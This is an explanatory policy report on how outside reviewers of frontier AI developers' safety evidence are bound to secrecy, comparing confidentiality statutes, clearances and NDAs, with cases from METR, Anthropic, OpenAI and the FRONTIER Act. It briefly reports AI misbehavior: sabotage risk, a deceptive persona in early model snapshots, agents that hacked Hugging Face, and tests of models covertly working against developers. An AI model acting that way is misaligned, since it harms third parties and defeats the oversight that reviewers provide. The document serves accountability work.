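# Confidentiality Statutes Instead of Security Clearances for Outside Reviewers of AI Safety Evidence

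## How does a confidentiality duty differ from a security clearance?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for dangerous abilities and behavior but publish only part of what they find. Outside reviewers sometimes read the rest, and whoever gives them access wants assurance that they will keep it confidential. In the United States, the best-known form of assurance is the security clearance, a government decision, made after a background investigation, that a person may receive classified information. A statutory confidentiality duty is a legal ban on disclosing certain information that comes with a person's role and carries penalties set by statute. Bank examiners and tax officials read loan files and tax returns under such duties, and the work itself requires no clearance. Whether the same arrangement could work for AI depends on what outside reviewers would read and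 how each legal instrument would affect them.

### What safety evidence contains

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define frontier AI systems as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A frontier AI developer's safety evidence is its unpublished material about risk: full risk reports, test results, incident records and descriptions of safeguards. In a risk report, the developer makes a case for how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe and explains what limits that likelihood. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

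Even at that length, the public version omits some material. In the table of contents of the February 2026 edition, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "Appendix redacted".

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has read several of these reports unredacted. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives the fullest list of what that involves. The pilot report concerned the chance that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might act on its own to sabotage its developer or others. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, a draft critique by an internal stress-testing team, sample data from its tests of the models' behavior, and the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds. METR then asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, what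 had happened with a "deceptive AI persona" seen in early snapshots of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report or the work it relied on. Anthropic answered some questions in writing and others on calls with staff.

For the public version, Anthropic removed technical details about how it filters training data, how it trains models, how model generations differ, and where its internal research stood. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and METR accepted both reasons. But METR said that some of the redacted information mattered to its verdict, including an estimate of the increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used for Opus 4 and details of how Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 differed. METR relied on that information when it agreed that the low-risk finding extended to Opus 4.1, so readers of the redacted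 report could not have run the same check.

Brundage and colleagues argue that public material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. After reading the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and noted some low-severity misbehavior that Anthropic's own alignment assessment had missed. The private material can be extensive. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists five passages absent from the public text, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

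Some redactions are harder to defend than those in the 2025 pilot. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic removed one incident entirely from its August 2026 report, although a critique by its own model, Claude, had rated the incident among the most informative about alignment and recommended printing an abstracted version. The underlying problem, a person familiar with talks between developers and reviewers told Reuters, is that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risks (the story ran on NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). When the same number is both, redacting it to protect the intellectual property also removes evidence about the risks.

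### Four instruments

| Instrument | Who imposes it | When it acts | What it covers | Who enforces it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | A federal agency that sponsors the person | Before access, with continuing checks afterward | Classified information | The agency; prosecutors if there is a leak | The clearance, often the job, and possibly prison under separate laws |
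| Public trust determination | The hiring agency | Before or early in the job | Fitness for a position, not a set of documents | The hiring agency | The position |
| Statutory confidentiality duty | A legislature | From receipt of the information; the penalty follows a leak | Whatever categories the statute names | Prosecutors, and the agency as employer | A fine, prison or dismissal, depending on the statute |
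| Non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | The owner of the information, by contract | From signature; the lawsuit follows a leak | Whatever the contract defines | The owner, in civil court | Damages, a court order, lost access |

A security clearance has strict conditions. According to *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a reference sheet that RAND researchers wrote for the US government, the applicant must be a US citizen, and an agency must sponsor the person for a position that requires classified access. An adjudicator then weighs the applicant's record under 13 guidelines, including foreign influence, finances, drug use and the handling of protected information. After a favorable decision, the person must still have a need for the particular information and sign Standard Form 312, itself a non-disclosure agreement with the government,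 before seeing it. Under the procedures of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, if the government denies or revokes eligibility and the final appeal fails, the person must wait a year before seeking reconsideration.

The only punishment a clearance itself carries is its loss, though. People who leak classified material go to prison under criminal statutes such as the Espionage Act, which can apply even to someone who never held a clearance. The classified system therefore already combines a secrecy law with prior screening. This makes the choice between a statute and a clearance slightly misleading, and it is more useful to ask how much screening should come before a legal duty, and who should do it.

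A public trust determination is a US background check for sensitive but unclassified government work. It applies to jobs where poor judgment or misconduct could damage government operations or public confidence. According to ClearanceJobs (2025), a recruitment site for cleared workers, public trust determinations are based on part 731 of the federal personnel regulations, while security clearances are based on Executive Order 12968.

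The statutory duty requires no investigation or signature. Congress writes the ban, and it applies to anyone who takes the role. Under the Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses business secrets without legal authority faces up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. Willfully leaking tax return information carries a maximum sentence of five years. The owner of the secret does not have to sue and cannot end a prosecution by settling. Congress also writes the exceptions, so it can decide in advance who may receive the information, regardless of the owner's wishes. The weakness of a criminal penalty is that it does not screen out unreliable people before they gain access. It may deter or punish a leak, but it cannot make the information secret again.

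The owner of the information drafts an NDA's restrictions and exceptions, subject to what the other side can negotiate. For example, METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that everything in its first pilots with GPT-4 and Claude had been under NDA, and that it had neither a right nor a responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies. Brundage and colleagues report that developers still tend to grant access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They would still use NDAs, and one of their suggestions is that a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under a restrictive NDA.

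### "Without a clearance" does not mean "without a check"

Federal rules make it unlikely that bank and tax staff see people's finances without vetting. Even where a job needs no clearance, regulations require an investigation into the person's suitability, according to DCSA's *Investigations & Clearance Process*. Every federal position must carry a sensitivity or public trust risk level, which determines the type of investigation, the US Geological Survey explains in *Personnel Suitability Guidance Position Sensitivity and Public Trust Risk Level Determinations*. Contractors are vetted too, Walsh and colleagues note. ClearanceJobs' *Why a Public Trust Isn't a Clearance but Still Matters* (2025) gives work at the Internal Revenue Service as an example of a public trust job.

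Bank examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, are federal employees, so the general rule on checks for federal positions applies to them. Examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, like other Reserve Bank staff, are not federal civil servants, so that rule does not determine what checks they undergo.

A public trust check is not always lighter than a clearance check. In fiscal year 2027, the government charges $4,460 for a high-risk public trust investigation and $455 for the investigation behind a Secret clearance, according to *Public Trust Positions* (2026), an article on a job board for cleared workers that cites DCSA's price list. The public trust questionnaire is 95 pages long and the clearance questionnaire is 136, and their first 18 sections are identical. Price and page count are rough measures of scrutiny, but they suggest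 that someone without a clearance may still have been vetted.

If a legislature applied the secrecy duty from bank or tax law to people outside government who review AI safety evidence, it would have to add any background check separately, because the existing check comes with the government job.

### One risk report, four instruments

The unredacted 2025 pilot report includes an estimate of the compute used for Opus 4. Suppose an outside reviewer posts that estimate online.

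A clearance would have had almost no bearing on the matter. Under the executive order on classification, officials may classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and a private company's account of its own training runs is ordinarily none of these. The reviewer needed no clearance to read the report, and holding one would have given her no right to see it. At most the leak might count against her if she later applied for a clearance, since the handling of protected information is one of the 13 guidelines. (Some safety evidence does touch classified subjects, and there the answer changes.)

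The public trust determination also doesn't cover the reviewer, for a different reason. An agency makes the determination when it fills a position, so no agency would make one for a reviewer at a nonprofit who holds no federal job or contract. If she had worked at a federal agency, it would have looked into her honesty and past conduct before trusting her with sensitive work, and that might have kept her from seeing the report.

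A statutory duty would suit this leak well if the statute covered people in her role and this type of information. A prosecutor would have to prove that she disclosed protected information without authority, but Anthropic would not have to show how much the disclosure had harmed it. Competitors would still have the estimate whether or not she was prosecuted.

Enforcement of an NDA would depend on the contract's terms and on Anthropic's willingness to sue. The company would have to prove a breach, and also a loss if it wanted damages, and the reviewer or nonprofit it sued might have little money to pay them. But a contract can let reviewers speak candidly. In the actual 2025 review, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions, including whether they struck a reasonable balance and whether any were material to METR's disagreements with the report.

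A government can also restrict unclassified AI technology without using any of the four. American Banker's *'Stop prompting, start delegating'* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used an export control directive to make Anthropic suspend access to two new commercial models for all foreign nationals, including the company's own noncitizen employees. The government excluded people solely by nationality, without investigating them, and the models remained unclassified.

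### How bank examiners entered the AI debate

The comparison with bank supervision reached US AI policy through a public consultation. In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. METR's *Updates* page includes a response dated June 11, 2023, when METR was still part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a section of the accountability report NTIA published the following March, cites an "ARC Comment" that held up the New York Fed as a model because it embeds a team within every major bank in New York. ARC also asked for auditors to have resources that simulate the access a thief would gain by stealing a model's architecture and parameters.

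NTIA attributed the bank model to one commenter. NTIA itself warned that outside access could endanger trade secrets and the controls that developers use against misuse. It concluded that someone must vet researchers before giving them access to certain components, then monitor and limit what they see. A footnote in another section of the report, *Increase Federal Government Role*, quotes a consultation comment from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that wanted audit standards to cover data access, confidentiality and the movement of auditors into industry jobs.

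Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, revived the idea in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's, and he cited the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks as a precedent. When Anthropic gave six METR researchers such access in October, it repeated the comparison, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story. By November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) had made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

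Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the analogy with bank examiners worked against Anthropic. Large banks get teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process, he said, while six people can cover one slice of one company's output. His objection was about numbers, but the legal arrangements differ too. A bank examiner works for a public supervisor under secrecy rules with the force of law, while METR's researchers work for a private nonprofit that Anthropic chose to admit.

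## What can outside reviewers of AI developers see now, and on what terms?

No US law entitles an outsider to read a frontier developer's safety evidence. METR's six researchers work inside Anthropic because the company agreed to it, and the reviewers at OpenAI are there for the same reason. Their contracts determine what reviewers may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish. In the autumn of 2026, developers and evaluators were still arguing over all three.

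### The October talks

In September 2026 Amodei promised that outside evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But in mid-October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the private negotiations, that as late as October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8 Anthropic appeared to have softened its position with some evaluators.

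The companies worried in part that staff embedded in one laboratory might carry proprietary information to a rival. One of Reuters's sources described two remedies under discussion. Laboratory employees would observe the embedded teams as they worked, and evaluators embedded at one laboratory could not work at another at the same time. Both remedies address a problem that a plain secrecy clause handles badly. A researcher who learns at one company that a training method failed can help the next company by avoiding that method, without disclosing anything, and the first company would have great trouble proving a breach.

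Reuters also saw an existing contract that can stop an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. Technology companies put such clauses in most of their contracts. In a safety review, though, nearly everything the reviewer learns is unpublished, so a broad definition of "confidential" would let the developer block publication of almost any finding.

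Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It also said that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports from firms that are new to it. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The claims about negotiating positions come from unnamed sources, but Anthropic's statement supports them on approval rights over new firms' reports.

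### What METR's team can open at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It would still withhold some safety material from the public, for the reasons it gave when it redacted the 2025 pilot report, but it would show that material to evaluators and have them report evidence and conclusions.

Reuters reported the same day that evaluators will get one of three tiers of access. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is now in this tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterward. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they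 may challenge in public. METR is in the third tier, which combines similar publication rights with access close to an employee's.

The six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. It says it withholds the architecture because of the risk of leaks, since these evaluators may also work for other companies. It also says it generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, so if METR thinks the architecture bears on a risk, it has to persuade the company it is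 reviewing to share them.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risk levels, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to cut passages that fall within narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly that it finds a cut excessive, as long as it does not reveal the withheld information. In return, METR's team has accepted binding agreements and works separately from the rest of METR, so that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This separation partly serves the purpose of the proposed ban on working at two laboratories. A month later METR also signed with OpenAI, so if either company did obtain such a ban, it must apply to individuals or teams, not to METR as a whole.

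A difficult case for these terms came soon after, on November 5, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them, on the grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers. METR was entitled to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

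METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. The redactions therefore do more harm than they would if the result were clear-cut, because another expert might interpret the evidence differently, but only people inside the arrangement can see it.

An earlier review under similar rules went better. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which nonpublic evidence went into the public version but, according to METR, had no editorial control. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except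 where the report noted otherwise. Two reviews are not much evidence, but the difference probably has more to do with subject and depth than with the wording of a redaction clause. Evidence of how a company sped up its research would also help a competitor do the same.

### OpenAI's narrower version

On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give evaluators employee-level access. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company said it would give them some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the list of resources, which includes model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and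 discussions with engineers.

Each assessor has its own assignment:

- Apollo Research will test whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It gets selected models, some of them unreleased, along with training data, flagged behaviors and records of interventions.
- Goodfire will analyze models during training runs. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish findings too.
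- METR will run two assessments, one of alignment and one of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

OpenAI published protocols with the announcement. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has headings for a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, employee discussions, conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", and publication after "responsible disclosure periods". In other industries, cool-off periods keep someone from moving directly from one company to its competitor.

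Critics objected mainly to the limits on talking to staff. Under the terms Apollo Research described, OpenAI approves in advance which employees the assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can request a company statement about things they learn informally.

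The last of these provisions lets an assessor turn an informal remark into something she can cite, but it does little for an employee who wants to raise a problem without her managers knowing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners and its decision to act voluntarily, but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI linked the program to its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the September promise.

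### Three dismissals

Employees who talk to outsiders risk dismissal. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by passing material to an outside AI safety organization, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story. The reports did not identify the material or the organization. Korbak has said he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Wall Street Journal did not link the dismissals to that work.

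The three then published an open letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety bodies. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety concerns, and warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking about risks. OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. They said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and declined to give details.

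Outsiders cannot settle which account is fairer, because the evidence is itself confidential and OpenAI holds most of it. The case does show how a private secrecy regime works from the inside. OpenAI wrote the rules on sharing, investigated the breach and chose the penalty, all without going to court. Reviewers depend on what employees tell them, and under a contract the company decides which of those conversations are authorized. A legislature could instead name the reviewers whom employees may tell. (Whistleblower laws already protect some disclosures, mostly to public authorities.)

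### What the evaluators asked for

In September 2026, evaluators tried to set common terms by issuing minimum conditions in a public letter. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. According to Reuters' summary, the signatories want independent control of findings, broad access to the laboratories and protection from retaliation. They also argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the laboratory it assesses, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

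Anthropic's first embedded partner, Accenture, is not fully independent of the company. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation, and Anthropic pays for it directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Anthropic's October post lists independence among the things evaluators need, including freedom from financial dependence on the company under review. Accenture may be large enough to literally meet that requirement, but it still has a customer relationship to protect.

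METR added its own proposal on October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's third tier meets at least the request for openness about redactions. Private interviews are harder to reconcile with a list of approved employees like the one Apollo described at OpenAI.

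Several evaluation organizations have also adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations. Under it, they disclose how an evaluation went and what conflicts of interest they had. One disclosure covered SecureBio's pre-release test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had agreed to five business days for the test, although the standard calls for at least 20 in many cases. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and got four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Readers could learn from the disclosure that the test was rushed, but SecureBio could not use the voluntary standard to obtain more time.

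### What a contract cannot do

A reviewer can hold a developer to its promises about access once the developer has signed an agreement, but no developer is obliged to sign or renew one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power and that only laws that required outside evaluation and specified how extensive it must be would change this.

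Money is not the main source of developers' power over outside reviewers, at least in METR's case. METR reports raising commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. But it has disclosed that this free use and its work on nonpublic models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies.

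The Hugging Face investigation shows how this dependence can affect a report. METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after flagging gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and the two groups changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to the company's feedback. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they praised the access they eventually had. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They were cautious because the next developer could refuse to let them in, not because the contract required it.

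Terms also differ between developers, and between projects by the same reviewer. In September METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text. In October its team at Anthropic gained the right to publish without a veto. By November METR was also working at OpenAI, which had scoped the assignment differently. Readers comparing two METR reports therefore need to compare their terms first.

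The company under review decides whether to sue over a leak, so it may pursue one that embarrasses it and overlook one that does it no harm, even if the second matters more to the public. Suppose a reviewer leaked a way to get past a model's safeguards on biological weapons. The developer could patch the flaw and choose not to sue, to avoid drawing attention to it, while someone else could use the same method on a different model. A prosecutor could take that second danger into account. The developer can also punish a reviewer without suing, by not inviting her back. Rumman Chowdhury, who was a US science envoy for AI under the Biden administration, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

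Developers' material can also leak through theft, even when reviewers keep their promise not to disclose it. METR (2026) describes protecting this material with phishing-resistant logins, preapproved devices, a list of the only applications that may run on its computers, and controls that limit researchers to transcripts from models they have permission to see. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A contractual or statutory duty not to disclose does little to prevent theft unless it also requires the reviewer to keep the material secure.

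A confidentiality statute would address some of these weaknesses, but not the first. It could set one rule for every developer and make public authorities responsible for enforcing it. But a ban on disclosing information doesn't give anyone the right to see it, so Congress would have to grant that right separately. The proposed FRONTIER Act would begin to do so by licensing private bodies to assess the largest developers.

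### What Washington has added

So far the federal government has encouraged outside review without setting its terms. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary document with four safety measures. One is a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". It doesn't specify how the reviews should work, so a company can choose a friendly reviewer, grant it a week of narrow access and still claim to have kept the pledge. Even so, OpenAI cites the accord as a reason for the November program.

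A second federal effort involves the government testing models itself. In June 2026 Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for developers to give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. The White House has since said it will keep the framework secret. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to stop issuing public reports on the models it assesses. About 100 organizations have access to models under the process, and the government has not published the criteria for choosing them.

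Because the framework's text is secret, the public cannot check whether it contains nondisclosure rules for outside experts, or what would happen to someone who broke them. Participation is voluntary for companies, and De Mooy points out that an executive order cannot create new penalties unless it enforces powers that Congress has already granted. Any secrecy rules that bind outside experts must therefore rest on an agreement they sign or an existing statute.

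## Do AI laws and bills put a confidentiality duty on reviewers?

A bill in Congress would give outside reviewers a legal right to read developers' safety evidence, which they can now read only with the developer's consent. But the bill leaves the secrecy terms largely to developers, so reviewers would still owe confidentiality mainly to the company they review. The European Union's AI law imposes a confidentiality duty but sets no penalty of its own for an individual expert who leaks. US states have so far focused on what developers must do.

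Besides any ban on disclosure, a reviewer needs to know what she can demand to see, who writes the terms, and what consequences she would face for a leak. Once a review reaches a public agency, anyone may be able to request it under a public-records law. The law may also require the developer to publish part of the review, in which case someone has to decide which part.

### Access by law, secrecy by contract

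The most detailed American text is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House in July 2026 after working on it with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

Under section 4(c), every "large" developer would have to hire a third party each year to audit whether it follows its own published safety framework. A developer is large if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the same period. Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the framework and the safeguards behind it are good enough and report at least every six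 months.

Both the auditor and the IVO would get "timely access" to the unredacted documents, records, systems and staff they reasonably need. A developer that refused could pay up to $1 million per day of violation. Because access includes staff, OpenAI would find it hard to defend its list of approved employees if the list kept an IVO from conducting a necessary interview.

The developer would still control how reviewers handle what they read. In the annual audit, it could require the auditor to read materials on the developer's premises, restrict note-taking and copying, forbid the auditor to keep or remove anything, and impose "confidentiality requirements". It could impose these restrictions to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. The bill doesn't otherwise require the restrictions to be reasonable.

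IVOs get better terms under section 5(e). The confidentiality requirements placed on them must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information", and an IVO must describe in its report any material limit on its scope or access. It could also refer a violation to the Attorney General. METR has no comparable recourse if it thinks a developer's contract is too restrictive.

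The narrower IVO clause omits public safety and national security, which are among the grounds for restricting the annual auditor. If an IVO discovered a way past a model's safeguards on biological weapons, the developer would have to argue that the method is its confidential business information. The developer would probably succeed, since companies guard the details of their safeguards, but commercial sensitivity is not the main reason to keep such a method secret.

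The bill also treats the two reviewers' files differently. The annual auditor may have to leave all its files behind, while an IVO must keep an unredacted copy of each report, and the materials supporting it, for at least five years. Each IVO would build up an archive of sensitive evidence outside the developer's control. The archive's protection would depend on the developer's security terms and on regulations that the Commerce Department has yet to write.

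An IVO could subcontract parts of the work to specialists such as a biosecurity laboratory. Under section 5(d), subcontractors must comply with every obligation that applies to the IVO for that work, including confidentiality, and the IVO remains responsible for the whole assessment. No equivalent rule covers specialists brought in by an annual auditor, so the developer would need to bind them by contract.

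### What a leak would cost

Suppose the reviewer who posted the compute estimate from Anthropic's 2025 pilot report had worked for a licensed IVO. Her employer could fire her, and Anthropic could sue over a breach of its terms. But the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no criminal penalty for a reviewer who leaks, and its civil fines for obstructing or misreporting a review apply to developers. The Act's only prison term, up to ten years, is for willfully violating an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model. General laws on trade secret theft could still apply to her.

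The IVO itself has more to lose, because Commerce would have to revoke its license if it failed to comply with its obligations under section 5. It is debatable whether those obligations include keeping to the developer's confidentiality terms, because section 5 lets the developer impose the terms but doesn't separately order the IVO to follow them. Commerce could settle this by regulation, since the bill requires it to write rules for processing sensitive information and protecting trade secrets, and to specify when an IVO must take corrective action or lose its license.

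The threat of losing a license is a weak substitute for a personal duty of confidentiality. Revocation would punish innocent colleagues, and might leave a developer without a reviewer if few organizations hold licenses. A regulator might hesitate to revoke a license over one employee's leak. The employee who leaked could also move to another organization, since the bill licenses organizations, not individuals.

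A separate provision, Section 5(q), could protect an IVO from the consequences of a much worse leak. It makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over losses caused by, or related to, a catastrophe involving a model they assessed. The sponsors presumably wanted to keep IVOs from being sued whenever a model they had reviewed did harm. But the wording is broad enough that it might also cover an IVO that carelessly exposed the method for getting past the biological safeguards, if someone then used it to kill many people. The victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The immunity would not affect the developer's own contract claim over a leak that led to no catastrophe.

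### Copies in government hands

An IVO would send each full report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. Commerce staff are federal officials, so the Trade Secrets Act already covers them. The more obvious way for the material to become public would be through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from federal agencies.

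Section 5(r) exempts from FOIA the assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials given to Commerce under section 5. It does not mention filings under section 4, which include reports of critical safety incidents, regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, and unredacted copies of documents published with redactions. The department would have to limit access to incident and internal-use reports to staff who need to know, but that limit would not exempt the reports from FOIA. To withhold them, the department would need one of FOIA's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. That exemption would protect much of the information, but a requester could sue to challenge the department's decision.

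The bill leaves a larger gap at the state level. Under section 5(k), a state attorney general can opt in to receive IVO reports. The bill exempts the reports only from FOIA, which applies only to federal agencies, so the confidentiality of a state's copy would depend on that state's public-records law. Most of these laws protect trade secrets in some form, but a developer would have to rely on many different rules and on the security of many offices. The bill lets Commerce regulate the secure transmission of reports to the states but does not address what happens to them after they arrive.

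### What the public would see

Within 30 days of receiving an IVO's report, the developer would have to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods for preventing risk, public safety, national security or personal privacy. It would also have to describe and justify each redaction.

If an estimate of training compute is a trade secret, the developer may redact it however much it matters to the finding, because the bill has no balancing test. But Commerce receives the full report, and the Attorney General can see it on request, so the developer and its chosen reviewer would no longer be the only people who know what was redacted.

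It also creates a way to dispute redactions. If the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general considers a redaction too broad, the Under Secretary can examine the full report in private and must decide within 30 days whether the redaction meets the standard. Neither the IVO nor the public can start this procedure, but the IVO could refer an improper redaction to the Attorney General as a violation of section 5, which carries the daily fine.

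The bill as introduced does not give the IVO its own right to publish. Under its current voluntary agreement with Anthropic, METR can say publicly that it finds a redaction excessive. An IVO would have to negotiate for that freedom or argue that a ban on such comments was not "narrowly tailored". The annual auditor would have even less protection, because the developer publishes the audit report "with appropriate redactions" and no official reviews those redactions under the dispute procedure.

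The two reviewers also differ in whom they may warn. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill gives the annual auditor no such channel. It does let members of the public confidentially report critical safety incidents, but it does not expressly override a confidentiality term that would stop an auditor from doing so.

### A bill still in motion

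The FRONTIER Act came from a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June and later split among House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Energy and Commerce Committee received the frontier safety bill. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces could be recombined for a floor vote in December.

Those plans changed when Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico story reporting that Trahan has begun reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte. The reported changes would let states keep stricter AI laws, expand incident reporting, and add disclosures and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. None concerns a reviewer's duty of secrecy. Any bill not passed before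 the current Congress ends in early January must start again in the next one.

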